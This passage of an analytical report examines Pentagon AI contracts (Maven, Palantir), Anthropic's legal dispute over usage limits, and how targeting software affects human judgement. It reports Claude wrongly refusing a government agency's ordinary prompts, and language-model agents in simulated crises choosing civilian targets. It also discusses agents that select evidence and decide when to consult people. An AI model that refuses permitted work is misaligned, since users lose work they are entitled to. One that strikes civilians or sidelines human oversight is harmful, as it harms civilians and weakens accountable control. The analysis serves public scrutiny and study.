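Google was Project Maven's best-known early contractor. Thousands of its employees protested, and in 2018 it announced it would not renew the contract. Palantir later became the main supplier. In May 2024 the US Army awarded it a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million, to almost $1.3 billion. In August 2025 the Army combined 75 contracts involving Palantir's software into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. These figures are spending limits, and actual payments may be much lower.

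In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a program of record, Tom's Hardware reported. This gives Maven its own line in the long-term budget, so it no longer depends on money for prototypes. Congress still votes on the money every year, so the status is not fully permanent. It belongs to the program rather than to Palantir, and the Pentagon could in principle keep Maven and change the contractor. But a secure budget gives every command a reason to build its routines around the software it already has.

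Palantir supplies only part of Maven. When the detectors failed in the Ukrainian snow, staff turned to Microsoft and Amazon for better ones, so those companies had the power to update some of the image models. Palantir supplied the platform that displayed the results. Published accounts don't establish who owned the new weights, or whether the Pentagon could have given them to a competitor to retrain.

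Operators accept and dismiss detections on the platform, and the system can save each click. Even if the Pentagon owns every record, Palantir's engineers will learn which data feeds break, which fields analysts leave blank and which alerts they ignore. This is a modest inference from how such software works.

### Storing what the field throws away

Most military recordings never reach an archive, and in December 2024 Anduril and Palantir announced a partnership to change that. Anduril makes drones, sensors and Lattice, the software that connects them. Under the plan, Lattice and Anduril's portable computers would store data in the field and pass it to Palantir's software, which would organise and label it for AI developers to train models on. The trained models would then be sent back to equipment in the field. The two companies would operate most of this loop, using government-owned data.

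A company that runs the recorder influences which data is kept, even if the government owns that data. A drone with limited storage has to discard some footage. If its software keeps only the clips in which the detector gave some object a score above 0.5, the government ends up with selective labels, because the data leaves out clips in which the detector missed every object. The government therefore needs to set the rule for what to keep, even if a contractor writes the software.

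### What the July 2025 agreements exchange

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting".

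Under all four agreements, the companies and the Pentagon exchange information. The companies may receive test datasets for military uses, as well as briefings on missions and threats that are meant to inform what they develop and release. In return, they brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and what they expect future models to do. Their engineers and policy staff also join Pentagon personnel in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. One stated aim is the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

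A briefing doesn't change a model's weights, so this exchange is not strictly a data feedback loop, but a company can still learn from it much of what it would learn from the records. For example, a military test set might contain 500 questions about intercepted messages, and a model might fail 60 of the 80 that involve one regional dialect. The developer can learn that the next version needs more examples of that dialect without keeping any of the messages, and it can commission civilian ones. The Pentagon still owns its test set, and the company has a better model that it can also sell elsewhere. If the company trained on the test questions themselves, the test could no longer show whether a model was ready for release, because a high score might only reflect memorised answers.

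OpenAI's papers go further, with an amendment dated 27 February 2026 that provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. The amendment also has a section on "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts covering classified networks.

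Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies data and warfare, told the outlet that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contracts are good evidence of close cooperation, but they don't establish that any of the four companies retrained a model on combat records.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, considers this a conflict of interest. A company has an obvious reason to emphasize risks that make its products sound powerful and omit those that make them sound unreliable. But it also knows things about its models that outside testers don't, so the Pentagon would be foolish to ignore its forecasts. The Pentagon needs someone independent to check them, but its operational test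 office has lost about half its staff.

### The disputed wording on refusals

Developers train language models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's public chatbot, for example, won't help plan a specific attack or select targets for a strike, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI*. Unlike a contract clause, a trained refusal doesn't depend on someone noticing a breach.

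Two of the documents released to The Intercept concerned OpenAI models for national security work that would have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be a Pentagon draft. He said the company had rejected the wording, had never agreed to such language, and had signed a contract that does not contain the phrase. A Pentagon representative said that no active contract contains it. TechRadar reported that a Pentagon lawyer first confirmed the document, then withdrew the confirmation.

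OpenAI hasn't published the full contract, so outsiders can't check both parties' account of it. That account is plausible, since customers often ask for more in a draft than they get in the final contract, but the draft is still evidence of what somebody at the Pentagon wanted.

"Minimal refusal rates" would also make a poor specification, because a model that refused nothing would have the lowest rate. Suppose staff send a model 1,000 requests, 980 lawful and 20 unlawful, and it refuses 50 of the lawful ones and 15 of the unlawful ones. Its refusal rate is 6.5%. A perfect model would refuse only the 20 unlawful requests, a rate of 2%. A sensible contract would set separate limits on lawful requests refused and unlawful requests accepted.

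Wrongful refusals are a problem for government users. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of its prompts. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, says Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome.

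### Training on data that companies don't own

The Pentagon had let language models read secret documents on classified networks but had not let companies train the models on those documents. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing how companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays that report, the training would take place on a copy of the model in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it rarely, and only with a security clearance. Officials first wanted to test how well the models handled unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

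Training on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could bring language models into the data feedback loop.

Owning the data would give the Pentagon the first two powers. The reports don't specify who would own the weights of the trained copy. Even if the Pentagon owned them, it would still depend on the company for the general-purpose model underneath. When the company finishes a better model, engineers can't simply copy over the changes made to the old weights, so they have to train the new model on the secret data again. The company would need the Pentagon's permission each time.

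Training one model on secrets with different clearance levels creates another problem. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that Aalok Mehta, who led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, pointed out that a model used across the whole department might give people information they aren't cleared to see. A trained model doesn't store what it learned in separate files, so it can't be locked file by file as an archive can. The Pentagon could train one copy for each level of clearance, but it would then have to test and update every copy.

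Neither report shows that such training has begun. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes government-tuned models recently added to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. That platform is unclassified, so its models are not evidence that the classified plan went ahead.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The Anthropic dispute gives the clearest account of what the company and the Pentagon could each do, because they had to set it out in court. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov's monitor gave prompts a risk score, but it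 couldn't block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

Claude's weights stayed fixed in use, so to change its behaviour Anthropic had to train a new model that completely replaced the old one. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then tested the new model on realistic prompts before the Pentagon deployed it. Anthropic didn't run or supervise these tests.

This arrangement protected military secrets and kept Claude outside the data feedback loop, since Anthropic couldn't retrain a model on records it never received. It also kept the company from knowing how people used its product. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike on the Iranian school, he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept.

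Anthropic's policy for Pentagon users permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

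Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made a more practical complaint when he said that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting in December 2025, told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If his account is right, the objection is serious, because an officer whose target will leave in ten minutes can't wait for a company to answer the phone. The California district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

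On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. The formal decision followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language, writing "I think we are very close here".

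### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. The district court in California ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. A memo by Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely abandoned that claim. The court also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process.

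On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic did this by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but considered them irrelevant to the definition. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority attributed the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the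 law did not cover Anthropic.

The two rulings concern different laws and, in effect, different powers. The California court closely examined whether Anthropic could alter a model already in use, which it could not. The Washington court considered what a developer puts into a model before delivery. The government's argument had also shifted in that direction. In MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* (2026), Anthropic complains that the Pentagon was now claiming its designation had never depended on a particular view of the company's access to the model after delivery.

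If the majority's reading stands, it could affect many other suppliers. OpenAI says its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The supplier of an image detector also shapes what its product does, for instance by training it to treat ambulances as a separate class. The majority referred to functions that the department considers necessary and authorised by contract, which limits the ruling somewhat. But that wording gives the department's opinion a lot of weight in deciding whether a design choice is a security risk.

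Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Its lawyers argue that the judges overlooked evidence of retaliation, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Until the court decides, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the September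 ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government.

### The argument that firms are gaining control

No company in the documented cases holds all six powers.

| Power | Ukraine's Avengers Labs | Claude in Pentagon systems | Planned training on classified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the data | Defence ministry | Pentagon | Pentagon |
| Permission to train | Defence ministry | No training on operational records reported | Pentagon |
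| Owning the weights | Companies take them away | Anthropic | Not reported |
| Issuing updates | Companies, using the ministry's data | Anthropic trains; the Pentagon decides whether to install | Not reported |
| Restricting use | Not reported | Anthropic, by contract and through training | Not reported |
| Inspecting the system | Companies test in the ministry's sandbox | The Pentagon tests outputs; Anthropic knows how it trained the model | Not reported |

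Control may nevertheless be shifting to companies. A detector needs recent operational data to keep up with the enemy, so whoever trains it needs regular access to that data. The company's engineers then learn things that ownership clauses don't cover, such as which units label carelessly and which of last year's fixes made the detector worse. A competitor given the same archive would lack this knowledge, so the first company becomes harder to replace with each round of retraining. Outsiders also can't inspect a proprietary system to see whether the customer is getting a good one.

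Suppose a company has retrained a detector 30 times, and its engineers know why ten of those rounds made it worse. A new supplier with the same footage but without that knowledge repeats five of the ten mistakes. If each mistake causes a two-week delay, units spend ten extra weeks using an ageing detector. The customer could avoid most of this delay by owning a log of the data, settings and test results from every round.

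The Brennan Center questions whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor the performance of proprietary systems. A lack of such data would be more worrying than secrecy towards the public, because a military that can't measure how well a supplier's model performs can't tell when to replace it.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, traces some of the pressure to venture capital in *From Blitzkrieg to Blitzscaling* (2025). Venture funds expect most of their investments to fail and a few to grow enormously. If a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies, wants to triple its money and loses everything on nine of them, the tenth must return 30 times what the fund paid. A company that sells targeting software has few possible customers, so it can grow that fast only if governments buy quickly and on a large scale. Schwarz argues that investors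 and founders therefore push for faster procurement, and that their enthusiasm for speed and disruption changes what armed forces regard as normal.

Her account fits Anduril, which grew on venture capital, better than today's Palantir, which has been publicly traded since 2020. Armed forces also have their own reasons to move quickly, as Maven's first winter in Ukraine showed. Investors' motives can help explain why the Pentagon buys so much so fast, but they don't determine who holds the data labels or model weights afterwards.

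Campaign groups have raised related concerns. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, surveyed 50 technology companies in 2019 about their policies on lethal autonomous weapons. Privacy International, a British group, co-wrote a 2020 report on Palantir's contracts with British public bodies. One of these, for a National Health Service data platform during the pandemic, initially cost £1, and by the end of 2020 Palantir had a two-year contract worth about £23 million. Charging almost nothing at first makes commercial sense if the supplier expects that leaving will be expensive for the customer.

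### Replacing Claude and keeping Palantir

In 2026 the Pentagon removed one supplier from Maven and kept another, which allows a rough test of what companies control. According to Vincent, Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the military's classified systems had moved off Anthropic's models, and that all work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago". He expected the rest to move by the end of the month. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline, set on 5 March, passed on 1 September, so the last 10% was late. But the change inside Maven was quick for software that staff had been using in a war.

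The Pentagon had plenty of alternatives to Anthropic. DW reported agreements with seven companies to put AI on classified networks, and The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* lists eight, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The announcement describes the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use", which is close to the wording Anthropic had refused.

Claude was probably easy to replace because people gave it instructions in ordinary language, which its competitors also accept. There is no report that anyone had retrained it on the Pentagon's combat records, so the Pentagon didn't have to recreate years of specialised training. The argument that a model becomes harder to replace as it is retrained on combat data therefore doesn't seem to apply to Claude.

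Replacing Claude quickly doesn't mean the new models do the job well. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok "way faster", but he was a leading party to the dispute and gave no error rates. One unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to features those systems lacked, such as AI agents and access to email. A proper comparison would test Claude and its replacements on the same intelligence tasks and have people who didn't know which model wrote each answer count the mistakes.

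Palantir's platform would be much harder to remove. More than 100,000 people use it. If each needed eight hours to learn a replacement, training them would take at least 800,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The data feeds would also have to be rebuilt. The difficulty comes mainly from these data connections and users' habits, not from retraining the software.

The Pentagon kept Palantir, but it may have been able to leave. It had no public quarrel with the company and no reason to try. Google's departure in 2018 didn't end Maven, although the project was far smaller then. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports the lock-in argument for platforms but counts against it for general-purpose language models. Image detectors probably fall in between, since several companies can train them if the Pentagon holds good labels.

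### The state as buyer and owner

People who think the state remains in charge can point to the Pentagon's behavior. It changed its terms, expelled a supplier that refused them and signed up that supplier's competitors within months. Even the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its vendors. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in wartime procurement, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

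The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it adds that a vendor that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. The first point, about who should decide, is hard to dispute. The second presupposes that vendors have such power, which is much of what Schwarz and the Brennan Center fear.

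The state has the most control over permission to train and over how the software is used. Without access to the footage, a company can't train next month's detector, and it can't enforce its own contract if it can't see the prompts. The state has less control over updates and inspection. It could forbid Claude, but it couldn't build Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, itself. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, White House officials were discussing cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

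Michael has said that relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever one thinks of the dispute. Having several suppliers helps as long as they remain separate. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) opens with a 1993 Pentagon dinner, later called "the Last Supper", for about two dozen executives from leading defence contractors. A wave of mergers followed and left the Pentagon with far fewer companies to choose from. The Pentagon already depends on a single company for Maven's platform.

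The Pentagon could find out how replaceable its detector suppliers are without dismissing any of them. It could give a second company a year of footage, labels and training logs, withhold the test images, and ask for a working detector in a month. If the second company's detector does much worse than the current one at equal recall, the current supplier has something the Pentagon needs and doesn't own.

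## What the loop does to human judgement

Armed forces usually promise that a person will make the final decision about a strike, regardless of who trains the detector. The value of that promise depends on what the person can do before deciding, and software can change what they can do even when the rules about who approves strikes stay the same.

### Judgement, approval and supervision

Judgement means weighing the evidence, the law and the purpose of an operation, with the power to refuse. For the launcher at the farm, the officer has to ask whether the images really show a launcher, whether a strike would do excessive harm to the people in the farmhouse, and whether destroying the vehicle still serves the day's plan. An officer who may only choose between striking now and striking later isn't exercising judgement in this sense, however carefully he thinks.

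Approval is the act that authorises the strike, such as a signature or a click. It may follow from judgement, but the log entry is the same whether the officer studied the evidence for ten minutes or clicked out of habit. Supervision means watching a system for faults. A supervisor may notice that a detector has started marking haystacks as launchers and switch it off without assessing any particular target. "Human in the loop" can refer to judgement, approval or supervision, but only judgement protects the people in a farmhouse that has plausibly been mistaken for a target.

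Software can weaken judgement by leaving less time for each decision, encouraging people to defer to it, letting their skills fade, and turning past decisions into the standard for later recommendations. The first three effects can occur with any decision-support system, including one whose weights never change, but the last occurs only with a system that learns from past decisions.

### Seventy-two seconds per recommendation

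The best-known figures about Maven allow a rough calculation of review time. If 20 people did nothing but check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Nobody has reported a cell that works at this rate. The figures come from separate claims, one about the size of a targeting team and one about Maven's hourly output. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by a British group that tracks civilian harm, also states them separately.

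The 72-second figure assumes generous staffing. If each recommendation needs two reviewers, they have 36 seconds each. If only five of the 20 people may approve strikes, and one of those five must see each recommendation, the time falls to 18 seconds, close to the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer reported for Lavender. But many of the 1,000 recommendations would be easy to dismiss in less than a minute.

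The Maven user who spoke of signing off on 80 targets an hour instead of 30 gives a more direct estimate, since he was describing his own work. At that rate, he would spend 45 seconds on each target instead of two minutes. Whether 45 seconds is enough depends on what colleagues checked before the target reached him. If a full review takes ten minutes, 20 people can complete 120 an hour, and 1,000 an hour would require about 167 people.

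### Deference to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. Both can lead to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Faults in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed, as did a habit of relying on its automatic settings. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

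*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports alarming results from an experiment with simulated missile strikes. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times. The robot's opinions were random and disagreed with the participants' first answers half of the time.

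When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 students in the first experiment reversed 58.3% of their answers, and the 423 online participants in the second reversed 67.3%. Accuracy in these trials fell from 72.1% to 53.8% among the students and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, even though the robot had said at the start that it could make mistakes. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a machine disagreed through a text box, so a plain targeting screen would probably not avoid the problem.

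Much of this deference made sense given what the participants believed. Suppose someone is right 72% of the time and thinks the robot is right 80% of the time. After a disagreement, the chance that the person's own answer is right is

(0.72 × 0.20) / (0.72 × 0.20 + 0.28 × 0.80) = 39%

so changing the answer is the better choice. The mistake was to believe that the robot was any good. Participants in the online experiment rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and nobody told them during the task how well either was doing.

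Real analysts can replay the video, request another sensor or ask a colleague. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble military procedures. Their experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show whether people defer more to a robot than to a confident stranger. But the lack of feedback does carry over to targeting. Officers who seldom learn whether a target was valid can't judge the software's accuracy much better than the participants could. Retraining makes this harder, because an officer who has learned when to distrust one version may be wrong about the next.

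Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Participants deferred to humans as well as to algorithms, and changed their answers most often for a well-tested human. Among advisers still in testing, they followed the algorithm more often than the human.

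The estimated chance that someone would switch after an algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could increase their reliance on software before further training reduced it.

But these percentages include cases where participants switched after good advice, so they are not rates of automation bias. The participants also got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, even with no time limit and an unobstructed view. That is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. The study is better evidence of how knowledge of AI affects reliance than of how trained analysts would behave.

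Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did better. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 of them the same task and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them.

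Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an algorithm, which gives about 524 trials with an algorithm's advice. The comparison uses 516 trials, close to that total, so it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer would then count as rejecting the advice.

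The cadets were volunteers from one course, not serving officers, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when more people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education explains the cadets' better results but don't claim to have proved it. Their experiment still resembles targeting more than the others do, because the participants were training to become officers and, in the easier rounds, could check the advice against the picture.

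Paul Lushenko has studied attitudes to AI among US cadets and other military personnel. According to Kahn and colleagues, his research shows that some military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it. One of his studies was a conjoint experiment, in which people assess hypothetical options whose features vary. Such an experiment can show which safeguards officers value, but not whether they would overrule a recommendation at the end of a night shift.

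People's accounts of their own deference can also mislead. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Holbrook's participants still gave way in most disagreements, perhaps because they faced a factual question about what a picture had shown. Targeting software mostly supplies factual claims of this kind, so an officer's moral reservations may never arise.

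People can defer more to a model as it becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose a model makes ten wrong recommendations in every 100 and reviewers catch six, so four get through. Retraining cuts the wrong recommendations to five, but reviewers who have grown used to a reliable system catch only one, so four still get through. A test of the model alone would show that its errors had halved, but not that the unit was approving as many wrong targets as before.

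Possible remedies include making people think before they see the advice and showing it only on request. Holbrook and colleagues cite research in which such measures reduced overtrust in a healthy meal-planning task. But their own participants committed to an answer before the robot gave its advice, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Reviewers probably also need something to check the advice against, such as the original footage and the current software version's measured error rate for that kind of object.

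### Fading skills

People usually get worse at a task they no longer do. An analyst who used to search entire videos for launchers may now see only the clips a detector has flagged, and after a year may have trouble finding a launcher that the detector missed. New analysts may never learn to search entire videos. The experiments were too short to measure this, because participants completed only 10 or 12 trials, and no armed force appears to have published tests of its analysts before and after they started using such software. It is therefore unknown how much skill, if any, targeting analysts lose.

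Any loss of human skill would matter most when the software fails. Maven's operators switched algorithms off when they noticed a drop in accuracy, but this safeguard works only if someone can notice the drop and do the work by hand. The feedback loop also depends on these skills, because people have to label new footage and recognise mistakes in the old labels.

Regular shifts without the software would keep analysts in practice and show how much they had forgotten. If a cell handles 80 targets an hour with the software and 30 without it, working unaided one day in ten would reduce its output by about 6%. That loss is acceptable in peacetime but hard to justify during an offensive.

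### Past decisions as the standard for new ones

Using officers' approvals as training labels can reinforce a model's factual errors. It can also turn one officer's tolerance for risk into a standard for everyone, even if nobody has made a factual error.

Suppose two officers review pickup trucks whose military use is uncertain. One reviews 300 trucks and approves 90% of them, while the other reviews 100 and approves 40%. Engineers then retrain the model on all 400 decisions. Since the officers approved 310 of the trucks, or 77.5%, the model gives similar trucks a score of about 0.78. This average becomes the standard although nobody chose it, and the more permissive officer counts three times as much in it because he reviewed three times as many trucks.

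The stricter officer now sees high scores for trucks she would have refused before, and may begin to doubt herself. If her approval rate rises to 60% and the workloads stay the same, the next round of training gives a score of about 0.83. The officers then agree more with each other and with the model, although no one has learned anything new about pickups.

The label also omits the reason for the decision. During an offensive in March, a commander may accept more risk to civilians on a certain road because an enemy attack is imminent. By June the front is quiet, but a model trained on the March approvals still ranks traffic on that road highly. People also follow outdated precedents, but a new officer can ask a colleague why he approved a strike, whereas a score of 0.78 doesn't show why the earlier strikes were approved.

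Strike records can carry an assumption forward in the same way. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a force that counts the people it killed as combatants unless someone proves otherwise.

Armed forces can limit this effect by training models on what an object was, such as a pickup with a mounted gun, and leaving strike approvals out of the labels. Someone who knows the current circumstances should decide whether a force may attack that pickup. If engineers do train on approvals, they should at least compare officers' approval rates on the same cases first, so that commanders can see any disagreement before training averages it out.

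### Agents that select the evidence

A language-model agent can draw on past decisions without being retrained. It can store notes on earlier observations and decisions, then use them as input for later tasks.

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents to combine battlefield data or manage battles in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future. Davidovic is a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, and her paper is a conceptual argument without an experiment. It has four main premises:

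1. Armed forces use these agents to combine sensor data and analyse intelligence, or soon will.
2. The agents take over initiative and interpretation from people.
3. The selection and analysis of data largely explain why a force strikes one target rather than another.
4. Acceptable use requires human judgement to be a key part of that explanation.

She concludes that where agents do this work, human judgement becomes ineffectual and the requirement goes unmet.

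The evidence for growing use is mainly about intentions. Hegseth's January strategy calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people command autonomous vehicles in plain language. Davidovic's premise is plausible as a forecast, but she concedes that there is no public evidence that Lattice, the Anduril platform she uses as her main example, relies on language-model agents.

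To show how initiative and interpretation shift, Davidovic imagines a commander who believes one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks an agent to find out which. The agent can direct another sensor at the trucks, weigh a patch of blue on three cameras that matches the hostage's clothes, and divide the search into smaller tasks. If its notes show that shade once changed a vehicle's colour, it may proceed with less certainty than usual. It may also decide when to consult a person. Davidovic thinks even a written rule about this would not help, because the language model would have to interpret it.

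That objection applies only to rules the model interprets. Ordinary code can block any recommendation that lacks confirmation from two sensors, whatever text the model produces. Davidovic herself recommends keeping some parts of the control software outside the model's interpretation. So how much initiative people lose depends partly on how engineers build the system.

She supports the premise about data with an analogy. A police officer gives a prosecutor evidence against a suspect but leaves out a video that supports his alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent man. The officer's omission explains the mistake better than the prosecutor's signature does. The analogy is a good answer to the view that a final signature is enough, but commanders have always relied on staff to select evidence for them. The important difference is that an agent, unlike a human analyst, can't answer for an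 omission or be punished for it.

The argument is weakest where it concludes that human judgement is ineffectual. Davidovic describes the minimum as human judgement being a "key part" of the explanation, and later as it being at least a part. A commander who sets the aim, limits the area, considers the likely harm to civilians and refuses a third of the recommendations contributes a substantial part, even if an agent selected the evidence. This judgement is ineffectual only under a stricter standard that also requires people to select the evidence, and many headquarters without any agents would struggle to meet that standard.

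Davidovic anticipates three objections. The first is that people exercise judgement when they design and test an agent. She answers that their intentions are too remote to explain what it does months later. The second is that people could monitor the agent, but she replies that only another agent could keep up. She is probably right about continuous monitoring, but an audit doesn't have to keep up, since staff can examine 50 of 1,000 cases in full the next day. The third is that a person still takes the final decision, which she answers with the example of the prosecutor.

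An experiment could test how much the selection of evidence matters. One group of officers would decide cases using the evidence the agent selected. Another group would decide the same cases but also get everything the agent had left out and enough time to study it. If the two groups' decisions differed in 2% of cases, the selection would have done little harm, but a difference of 30% would mean it had largely determined the outcome before anyone saw a recommendation.

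The choice of language model can matter too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested three models in 90 simulated crises. All three sometimes chose civilian targets, but Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Newer models have since replaced these three, none of which had been adapted for military use, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Still, the gap suggests that changing the model can change how much civilian harm the recommendations involve, even when the approving officer stays the same.

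Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic. She wants governments to stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it can't work, and to put more effort into testing, fixed limits and oversight. Her argument doesn't cover object-recognition software such as the detector at the farm. She accepts that human control can reduce the risks of such software, presumably because a person can check the picture to see whether the box is in the right place.

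### What software can add to judgement

Unaided human judgement is a low standard to compare these systems against. Holbrook's participants got 28% to 35% of their first answers wrong before the robot gave any input, and the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to trust their computer. Wood and colleagues list framing effects, where the way information is presented can change a decision, among the risks of decision-support systems. Human briefers also frame information, and it is easier to make every screen show the chance of error than to make every briefer mention it.

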